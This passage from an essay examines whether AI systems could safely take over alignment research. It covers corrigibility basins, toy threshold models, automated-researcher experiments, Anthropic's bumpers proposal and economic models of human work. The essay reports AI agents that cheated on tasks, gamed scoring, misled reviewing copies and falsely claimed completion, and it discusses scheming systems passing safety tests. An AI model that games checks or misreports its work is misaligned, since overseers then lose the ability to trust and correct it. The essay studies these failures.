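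The AIs need good judgement about questions on which they get little feedback, such as when to build a more capable model. They also have to do their best on work that nobody can check. A person can run a program to see whether it works, but might need years to check several years of conceptual research. And the AIs have to stay aligned over a huge amount of work. Redwood Research imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running for months at perhaps fifty times human speed, so each copy might do a decade or two of human work. In that time they would learn more about their situation, and ideas that change their aims could spread between copies. Even so, Redwood guesses that the difficult part is getting AIs that can safely match top experts for, say, a month, and that going from there to a decade is easier.

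Nobody knows what level of alignment would be sufficient. Redwood Research suggests aiming for AIs with abilities and judgement competitive with those of top human experts in safety research, and motives about as good as those of a group of fairly virtuous researchers. Top experts disagree strongly about AI risk, which might suggest that their judgement isn't good enough. According to the essay, however, evidence could settle many of these disagreements, and the AIs could pursue several strategies at once. Poor judgement within the range of reasonable experts might make the work five times slower, but the work wouldn't be much more dangerous if the AIs had a moderate amount of time.

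Redwood Research advises against waiting for much more capable AIs, because they are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. On this plan, the handoff comes before superintelligence, and the AIs put in charge decide whether and how to build it. The most important threshold might therefore be one that people have to get a system past while it is still roughly as capable as they are.

Staying in the basin also takes effort, which Redwood Research calls a tax and measures relative to the effort needed to make the AIs more capable. If a new model takes 100 units of research to build and another 50 to keep in the basin, the tax is 50%. According to the essay, the tax could be negligible or as high as ten times the research on capabilities. This work uses up the developer's lead time, though the AIs might gain more time by helping to arrange agreements with rivals.

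Redwood Research estimates that AIs that start out good enough would have a greater than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate amount of lead time, such as one month. The estimate is a personal judgement, written with a question mark after the 90%, and the good start it assumes may be the hardest thing to achieve.

The essay expresses fair confidence that something like the basin exists. It grants that the basin may not exist, but says a more plausible worry is that it is very hard to reach. If there is no basin, people could still give AIs other jobs but couldn't rely on them to make further handoffs safe. People would need another plan, such as a pause of several decades for human research. The lack of a basin would be bad for safety, but it would also undermine the claim that the window closes, since no system would be good enough to make outside work redundant.

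### A toy model

A small difference at the start can matter a great deal if there is a threshold. Give each system an alignment score between 0 and 1, and put the threshold at 0.60. Each generation designs the next one, and the distance from the threshold grows by a factor of 1.5 each time:

$$x_{n+1} = 0.60 + 1.5\,(x_n - 0.60).$$

| Generation | Start just above | Start just below |
|---|---|---|
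| 0 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.533 |
| 7 | 0.942 | 0.258 |

The two lines of systems start 0.04 apart and are 0.68 apart after seven generations. In this model, outside work on the first system is most valuable near the threshold. Raising its score from 0.59 to 0.61 changes where the whole line ends up, but raising it from 0.30 to 0.32 makes almost no difference. People also need the most accurate tests near the threshold. If they can measure the score only to within 0.03, a system that appears to be at 0.62 could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.65.

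The threshold might also rise, because more capable successors are probably harder to align. Suppose it rises by 0.02 each generation. A line that starts at 0.62 would reach 0.63 and then 0.635, but by then the threshold would be at 0.64, and the line would start to fall. It would have to start above 0.64 to stay above the threshold. Redwood Research makes the similar point that AIs need to be some way inside the basin to manage with limited time.

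So far the model has no luck in it. Suppose that each generation also has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake. The chance that twenty generations in a row avoid one is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

and for a hundred generations it is only about 37%. But if each generation is better than the last at avoiding mistakes, so that the chance halves each time, the total risk can't exceed

$$1\% + 0.5\% + 0.25\% + \dots = 2\%.$$

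Over a long series, then, systems have to improve their alignment faster than their successors' growing capabilities add new dangers, not just keep it at the same level. If the 1% chance instead grew by a tenth each generation, about 44% of lines would fail within twenty generations.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a real threshold or growth factor. The model assumes that changes are smooth, although a new training method could change a system a lot in one step. It also ignores rivals, who might not leave time for even three careful generations. On the hopeful side, it leaves out people who inspect and correct each successor before it designs the next, and AIs that check each other. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* suggests using a varied group of AIs that are likely to go wrong in slightly different ways, so that they can notice and fix one another's faults.

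### Whether systems would repair their faults

The toy model's biggest simplification is that it gives each system a single score. A very honest system might have judgement bad enough to cause a disaster by itself, even if its average score were good. Redwood Research replies that people could temporarily make up for what the AIs lack. If the AIs were good enough at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later AIs were ready. This would work only while people could tell what the AIs lacked, and only until human slowness became too great a disadvantage.

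There may not be a single best state for a system to move toward. One of Dearnaley's commenters asks what happens to his argument if no perfect set of values exists. Dearnaley responds by supposing there are two slightly different ways to be fully aligned. A system far from both can improve for a long time by moving closer to both at once, and has to choose between them only when it is near enough for the two directions to differ. This is a good answer for early progress, but someone still has to choose eventually.

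A system may also preserve a small error. Christiano's argument works when the error is in the system's beliefs about what the overseer wants, since better evidence will correct it. But if the error is in the system's goals, his account of ordinary agents implies that the system has a reason to build successors with the same error. A real system could easily have both kinds of error.

Current AIs provide some indirect evidence about this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes one researcher's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on unusually difficult tasks. The AIs often overstated what they had achieved, skipped hard parts of a task and claimed to have finished. On very difficult tasks, they quite commonly cheated without making this clear. When they had other copies review their work, they sometimes gave instructions that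 made the reviews much less critical. Some of their write-ups fooled reviewers, occasionally even when the researcher had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. AIs that later worked on the same project often didn't report the earlier cheating.

The researcher doesn't think the AIs were pursuing a coherent hidden goal or deliberately sabotaging the work. He suspects that training had rewarded them for appearing to succeed. That makes the example more relevant to the threshold, because it suggests that a fault can get past several AIs without any of them scheming. The evidence is weak, though, since none of these AIs is a superintelligence, and an AI that reviews another's work is not its successor. The researcher gives a 70% chance that developers will greatly reduce this behavior within a year on tasks like his. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist on the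 tasks that are hardest to check, and a handoff would depend on those tasks.

A system also can't repair a fault it hasn't noticed. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* develops this objection, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over. The paper compares AI developers to engineers who can test a new type of cargo ship only on a lake. The engineers could fix every leak they find there and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear.

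For an AI, the ocean is the situation after it has run several large research projects, thought hard about its own motives and helped to redesign itself. Suppose the company's system behaves well because of a habit it has never examined. Once it examines the habit, it may decide to drop it. Until then, even a perfectly honest system would have nothing to report. The researchers might also make things worse by training it on every example of bad behavior they find, which could teach it to pass their tests without removing the underlying cause. The critic concludes that if developers rely on this kind of trial and error, corrigibility is nearly certain to fail at some point.

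One commenter asks why there can't be a middle stage, in which the AI has begun to notice a problem but still wants to tell people about it. The critic accepts that this could happen but thinks most changes would be more sudden, because people who realize a habit is working against them usually stop endorsing it immediately. Another commenter points out that people often take years to break a habit after they stop endorsing it, and that people usually lose their religion in stages. The critic agrees that religion is a decent analogy but replies that an AI doing AI research would have far better means of changing itself than a person does.

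This reply makes the middle stage look short, but it doesn't show that there won't be one. The critic became nearly certain by working through imagined designs and counting the flaws that tests would miss, and he admits that this method could overestimate the risk. He also accepts that each problem people catch improves the odds a little.

Noticing a fault isn't enough if the system doesn't regard it as a fault. A system that values impressive results slightly more than true ones might inspect itself carefully and find nothing wrong. Better self-inspection wouldn't help, because the system would still judge by the same distorted standard. People, or an AI with different flaws, have to find the fault because they don't share that standard. The system would then have to give more weight to what people want than to its own view of whether something is wrong, which is what Christiano means by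 corrigibility.

### Finding out which side a system is on

A developer might not know that its system is well above the threshold. Redwood Research expects behavioral tests to show developers how to improve their AIs, but not to provide high assurance. Some important tasks, such as building a smarter AI, are too dangerous to try even once as a test. The AIs themselves might not know how much work their own alignment still needs.

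The essay suggests some partial substitutes. Developers could test AIs in a field where people can judge the results, such as string theory, after removing the known results from the training data. They could ask the AIs to reproduce MIRI's unpublished research. They could also run a trial project lasting a fifth as long as the work planned for after the handoff.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes training AIs only on text written through 2020, then checking whether they can forecast events better than people and discover key results in major research fields. Under this proposal, the developer should defer to the AIs if they reach better conclusions than people otherwise would. But these tests mostly measure competence and judgement, so a scheming system could pass all of them. The developer would need other evidence about the system's motives.

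Almost no one has directly tested the basin of corrigibility. The researcher Max Harms proposes training AIs with corrigibility as their only goal, and expects almost-corrigible systems to help their makers improve them. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

Redwood Research thinks developers should defer to AIs when this looks better than their alternatives, which could happen while the risk is still extremely high. It adds that if time is short enough, it could make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming. A developer might therefore hand over the work to a system it believes is below the threshold, because it expects a rival to do worse.

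## Whether AI systems can strengthen the safeguards on their successors

To take over people's safety work, as the closure claim allows, an adequate system must be good at alignment research, including research on systems more capable than itself. A leading proposal for aligning superintelligence relies on the same ability and would start with systems about as capable as a human researcher.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out a version of the plan:

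1. People build an AI system that can do alignment research, and confirm that it isn't scheming.
2. Many copies of it work with people on how to align a slightly more capable successor.
3. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the successor is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the successor, which joins the research on the next system. People do less of the work each time.

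The hope is that if capabilities grow in small steps, each system will be able to solve the new alignment problem it faces. But the assessment of a successor also has to show whether people will be able to judge the successor's research. If they can't, they will have no sound basis for assessing the system after it, even if the successor isn't scheming.

### Where the plan comes from

In 2022 the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed aiming for a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith uses the term for AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also do it with this system's help, and others might succeed only with that help. People could go on supervising the system's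 work, so having it doesn't amount to a handoff.

People would eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak AI model supervises a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model trains on those labels. The strong model can outperform its teacher if it already has the relevant ability and the labels only have to bring it out. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

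$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score with weak labels} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}.$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the student would score 80% after training on correct labels. If the student instead scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.75.

### Three ways to pass the buck

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes three jobs that a developer could hand to an AI system. In a one-time handoff, the system does all the remaining work of creating a safe superintelligence. In an iterated handoff, it only has to build a more capable successor, which takes over from there. As an adviser, it tells the developer whether they should trust it with either of the other two jobs.

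Clymer thinks passing the buck to an AI system is safer than continued human oversight if the system is more capable than the people it replaces at everything the job requires, and stays more trustworthy than them until the job is done. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish. But the system only has to improve on human oversight, which may be weak by then. If agents complete ten thousand four-hour research tasks a day, the person who approves their work can't keep up and wouldn't notice if the agents faked the safety results.

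A one-time handoff is the hardest to justify, because the system has to stay trustworthy all the way to superintelligence. In an iterated handoff, each system has to stay trustworthy for only one generation, but it also has to choose and build a trustworthy successor. An AI adviser needs less power, since people still make the decision. But people would have to know that the adviser was honest and had considered the right questions, so Clymer wants them to understand for themselves what the job involves. He suggests combining the approaches.

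Clymer expects AIs to do most of the work of making superintelligence safe. Even in six months, agents running at ten times human speed could do about five years of research. He therefore thinks human researchers should mostly work on making the handoff to AIs safe, although some should prepare for the possibility that AI improves too fast for this.

### What has to go right

Carlsmith thinks any AI able to cause a loss of control could probably also do alignment research at the level of top experts. If so, someone will probably have a system with this ability for at least some time before a catastrophe, but the difficulty is getting it to do the research safely.

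People have to be able to evaluate what an AI system produces, either by examining the work itself or by examining the process that produced it. A reader who can't check a string theory textbook line by line may still trust it because she knows the professors who wrote it. Researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work. They may have much less evidence of this for an AI, so they would have to rely more on checking its work.

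Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. If an AI system claims that a new training method reduces lying, people can rerun the experiment, and if it claims to have proved a theorem, they can check the proof. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about the arguments. Experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first, then using a great deal of it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

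A scheming system could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Even an honest one might have too few examples of good alignment research to learn from, because the field is young. A developer might also have a capable, honest system but give the research too little time, computing power or staff. Carlsmith has no clever answer to these practical problems and says that people will have to do the work and make time for it. Even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough, in which case the plan fails however well people carry it out.

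### What automated researchers have achieved

Several experiments in 2026 tested parts of the plan. They used current AI systems, so they are only indirect evidence about what a superintelligence could do for its successors.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a model to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, using only a much smaller model's labels. They worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and shared their findings and code. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

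The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another method worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the human researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they hadn't found the right way to draw out what the larger model knew.

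The agents also found ways to get high scores without solving the problem. They could submit unlimited predictions, so they sometimes changed a single answer to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, although they were supposed to learn from the weak model's labels. The human researchers had tried to make the tasks resistant to cheating but had not predicted any of these tricks.

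Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to correct ten faults in AI models, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Researchers can already measure all ten with public tests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the relevant research and then tried one training method after another on a small open model, for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about half an hour on one processor. The agents saw their scores but not the test questions, and they couldn't train the model on a stronger model's answers. The experimenters rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

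The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The leading method for each fault also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

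Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it probably overstates how good their best method was. Researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources. The experiment is better evidence that agents can cheaply search through many more methods than people can. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

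The same paper includes a small test of whether one system can align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general index of AI capabilities (158 to Sonnet's 156). Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and brought the early version's score to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

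This experiment comes closest to the plan itself, but the difference in ability was small. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent was trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit that measured its success. None of the experiments tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. That matters because a developer would probably want to keep making a real successor more capable.

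Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in their main experiments. Most often, an agent reran an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck. In eight cases, agents tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating attempts produced a method that the paper reports as a winner. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that did might have cheated more successfully.

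### Research without a score to improve

Both groups gave their agents a clear measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differs from the data a model expects. For each question, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

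The agents did all the engineering for the research. They fixed problems with rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments, although people had to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

But the original authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with reasonable ideas, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the study of unfamiliar data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this reasoning "highly non-scientific." AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather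 than rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar problems. But two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the project's design and the interpretation of its results.

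The results are compatible. Agents can find good methods when someone has already decided how to measure success, but these agents did badly when they had to decide what would answer the question. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good tests. For now, that leaves people with important work. Automated researchers are also limited in what they can do about faults that nobody has noticed, because they have no test to improve against.

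AI developers already rely on AI in their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

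These are a company's figures about its own work, drawn from Slack messages and other internal records. They measure who did the research, not whether it was correct. Most of the research was not about safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research, and 12% of that used for research done by AI. Anthropic calls both percentages conservative because it counted work as capabilities research if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

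METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which included an earlier attempt to measure AI's contribution to the company's research by surveying staff. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the survey. The index uses work records instead, so the criticism doesn't apply directly, but the supervision it describes could still be limited. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitors screened every action, and only about 50 of the most serious cases a week went to people.

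### Research that is convincing and wrong

Suppose the company asks an honest AI system with roughly human ability whether its successor is safe to deploy. The system writes ten careful papers, all suggesting that the successor isn't scheming. The company's researchers check the papers, find nothing wrong and deploy the successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the conclusion could still be disastrously wrong, even though nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

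The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can test a model's mathematical ability by giving it mathematics problems, but they can't safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and judge what the results imply about the real system.

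Human researchers also make mistakes about this, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training an AI on human approval tends to remove only the errors that people notice. An AI may also make errors that no human would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents can produce more research than people have time to check, and later systems might use arguments that people can't follow.

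Errors in present systems are often easier to catch. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. These figures don't show how often such work would get past a careful reviewer, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible.

Even if all ten papers were individually sound, people could draw too strong a conclusion from them. Suppose that before reading them, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming. An honest successor would pass the test in each paper, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, the chance that a successor that passes all ten is scheming is

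$$\frac{(1/2)^{10}}{1+(1/2)^{10}} \approx 0.1\%.$$

But suppose all ten papers make the same assumption about how AI systems think, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, a scheming successor passes every test. The chance that the successor is scheming is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times (1/2)^{10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times (1/2)^{10} + 0.1} \approx 9\%.$$

A hundred more papers that relied on the same assumption would hardly lower this figure. The numbers are invented, but they show why a lot of research from copies of one system may be worth much less than it seems. The copies have the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. People would learn more from one study that didn't rely on the assumption.

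### Replies to the objection

Scientists have often corrected their mistakes through further research. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through a substance called the ether, but experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers may not get this chance, because a developer could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their reply is weaker if the developer keeps the system contained for a while after it is assessed.

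People could also train AIs on research they can evaluate and hope that good judgement carries over to research they can't. An AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, and then use what it learned to design better ones. But people can't directly check whether its judgement has carried over, because they can't reliably grade the better tests. They would need a good theory of how AI systems generalize, or some other way to evaluate the harder work.

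Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone, often by breaking a large question into smaller ones. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue over a safety assessment until their disagreement comes down to a single point for a person to decide. Some of those points may still be too difficult for people. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers to the smaller questions when their errors are correlated.

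People could also require AIs to write research in a form that is easier to check. Clymer suggests having them state every assumption and support each claim with evidence that a person can examine separately. Human reviewers could then sample parts of the argument and ask whether the AIs had considered particular objections. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, chosen to capture as much as possible of what the research shows. People would then have less to check, but the new results might omit the evidence that would have revealed a mistake.

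Unreliable research is a problem in other fields too. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because AI companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem and could apply the solution to alignment. But he worries that they might solve it too late, and that alignment research might be unusually hard to evaluate.

Nobody has measured how serious the problem is. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one group has an AI hide errors in a body of research and another group, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest having non-experts use AI to judge work that experts can check. Both experiments could show which ways of reviewing AI research fail even on easier problems, though neither would reproduce the errors of a superintelligence.

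### Catching mistakes and trying again

Anthropic's 2025 bumpers proposal assumes that developers won't understand alignment well enough to get it right the first time. The name refers to the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. After training a model, the developer would look for misalignment using about half a dozen largely independent methods, such as examining the model's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behavior. If any method found a warning sign, the developer would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. It would keep monitoring the model after deployment in case the tests had missed something.

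In a limited example given by Anthropic, tests showed that an early version of Claude 3.7 was cheating on programming tasks, and the company partly corrected this by changing the model's training. The proposal predicts that developers will usually need fairly few attempts to produce a model that passes testing, and that such a model will very likely be aligned. Neither prediction is certain, and a developer that keeps trying until a model passes could end up with one that is good at passing tests but not aligned.

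How much this matters depends on how often training succeeds. Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt produces an aligned model, and $e$ the chance that a misaligned model passes all the tests. If aligned models always pass and the attempts are independent, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,e}{a+(1-a)\,e}.$$

Suppose the tests miss only 1% of misaligned models. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the first model to pass has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, that chance rises to about 50%. The developer would then need about 50 attempts on average to get a model that passes, so a long series of failures would be a reason not to trust the first success. In practice, the developer would also learn from each failure, which could make later models more likely to be aligned or better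 at evading the tests.

Anthropic expects both of the proposal's main assumptions to become less reliable as systems become much better than people at reasoning. Existing training methods might no longer produce an aligned model, and a system much better than people at safety research could get around the tests in ways no human had imagined. The company hopes that automated researchers will have found other options by then. The bumpers are therefore meant to make the early automated researchers trustworthy enough to find something better.

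The Bowkis paper, co-written by Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that people can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans. Misalignment in these models is often easy to catch, because they write down what they intend to do or deceive people in obvious ways. Weak-to-strong experiments imitate the supervision of a more capable system, but the researchers have the correct answers and can check how well the stronger model did. People supervising a superintelligence often wouldn't have the answers.

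## What is left for people to do after a well-aligned superintelligence

If automated alignment research works, the company in the scene could end up with an adequately aligned superintelligence that people have let out of containment and begun to rely on. According to the closure claim, human safety work would then be redundant. A commenter on the essay *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research* extends this to the other problems AI brings, arguing that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve them.

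The redundancy premise is most convincing for research and other thinking, which a superintelligence by definition does better than people. But people also contribute to safety in other ways. They know what they want, they can agree or refuse to let the system do something, and they can check the system without relying on what it tells them.

### Having work without affecting the risk

One objection is that people would still have safety work to do even if a superintelligence were better at all of it. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. For the same reason, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to hire him and spend her time operating. A superintelligence's computing power is limited, as the surgeon's time is, so some safety work should be worth leaving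 to people. That may be true, but people can do this work without making any difference to the risk.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost, and computing power keeps growing. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the human labor spent on it, $Q$ is the computing power spent on it, and $\alpha$ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labor. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or computers do ever more of it, or each extra unit becomes enormously valuable. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and hospitality probably isn't.

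In the model, computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people did this work, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the economy would gain by moving some computing power to it. People still earn wages, because each hour they work saves computing power, but their share of total income falls toward zero. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), gives reducing existential risks as an example of bottleneck work that may attract this computing power.

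Say that replacing one human researcher for a year takes 10 units of computing power, and the company spends a million units on safety research. Its system then does 100,000 researcher-years of work, and 200 human researchers add another 200. Replacing them would cost 2,000 units, so the company has a reason to keep paying them. But they do only about 0.2% of the research, and if they all resigned, the risk would hardly change. (The numbers are invented.)

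This result depends on computers being able to do everything at a finite cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if there is at least one essential physical task computers can't do at any price, people keep some essential work however much computing power there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck is verification. Even if AI carries out 99% of the work, the 1% that is essential human oversight limits how fast the rest can go. On this view, people will be needed to decide what AI should aim for, check the results and accept liability for them.

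Computers will probably be able to do safety research, given enough resources. Consent and independent checking are more likely to be left to people, because part of their value comes from who does them.

### What people want and what they agree to

A superintelligence might learn to predict what people want better than they can themselves, so it would need to ask them for information less and less often. It still couldn't consent on their behalf, just as a surgeon has to ask a patient for permission to operate even when he is certain she would agree.

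Carlsmith doesn't count power that people hand over voluntarily as loss of control, so whether people agreed is part of what distinguishes a handoff from a catastrophe. Redwood Research wants the AIs that take over safety work to leave people to decide long-run questions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. Those AIs would stay corrigible to some group of humans, or to an institution that humans ultimately run, such as part of the US government.

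Many of the decisions left to people affect disasters other than a loss of control to AI. A few people might use an obedient superintelligence to seize power, or a whole society might commit itself permanently to a moral mistake. If $\Delta$ measures only the risk of losing control, people may have little left to contribute once the system is aligned. But if "catastrophe" includes a permanent dictatorship, their decisions could matter a great deal.

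### Checks that the system can't supply

Six months after the company starts relying on its system, someone asks the system whether it is still aligned. An aligned system would say yes, and a scheming one would too. If the company was 95% sure beforehand, it should still be 95% sure. Now suppose a separate team runs a test that aligned systems always pass and misaligned ones pass half the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is aligned rises to

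$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 97.4\%.$$

If the system designs the test, runs it and reports the result, the figure may go back to 95%, because a misaligned system could arrange to pass. The company could still use tests that the system proposes, as long as people or weaker AIs understand them well enough to check and run them.

Outside checks can be useful even if a system is aligned. A defender of the redundancy premise could answer that a test for misalignment finds nothing wrong with such a system, but the company doesn't know that it has one, and the checks can also find problems that alignment doesn't rule out. For example, an employee might secretly change the system's instructions, and the system might then faithfully carry out the altered ones.

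### Leaving later problems to the superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider whether people should work only on alignment and leave every other problem to an aligned superintelligence. They think leaving a problem for later is often sensible. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs by hand today makes a difference only for the short period before then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, because it will probably come late.

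Some problems will arise before a superintelligence can help solve them. People could use less capable AI to take complete control of a company or country, and a later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power if those people controlled it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because AIs can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have it.

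Other problems come later, but people must start working on solutions early. Treaties take years to negotiate. Leaders usually hold office for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in office. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years.

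Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will get superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. If, say, the value of a share is its square root, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20. Both countries could therefore agree in advance to share, but once one of them has superintelligence, that country no longer has this reason to agree.

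These are good arguments against working only on alignment beforehand. They don't show that people will be useful afterwards, and the chance for rivals to strike a bargain itself closes at about the time superintelligence arrives. But early work can keep some decisions open. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for a while, and people could then use superintelligent advice to decide how to share out the stars. People would still have to keep the agreement and be willing to listen to the advice.

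*We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research* is more pessimistic about early work. It argues that if AI transforms the world within a decade, conventional research won't solve problems such as the treatment of digital minds in time. It favors pausing AI development, though it also considers building AI of roughly human ability and using its help before anyone builds a superintelligence. It concedes that a pause might not help with moral problems that most people ignore, such as the suffering of wild animals. An aligned superintelligence might do better on these than people would, even if nobody had told it to.

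### When the system's values are fixed

If developers make a superintelligence's values permanent, they can't rely on it to correct a moral error in those values. If people in 1700 had built one with values that accepted slavery, it could have corrected their beliefs about medicine and astronomy, but it would have judged every argument for abolition by those same values. Its makers would have had to recognize that slavery was wrong before they built it.

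AI could make such mistakes last much longer. Human supporters of a regime can change their minds, and their children may disagree with them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could save a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Countries might also have AIs enforce treaties that neither side could cancel, even if both came to regret them.

Avoiding this kind of lock-in requires a way to change the system's values later. The system could revise them itself, or people could keep the power to correct it.

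### Letting the system do the moral thinking

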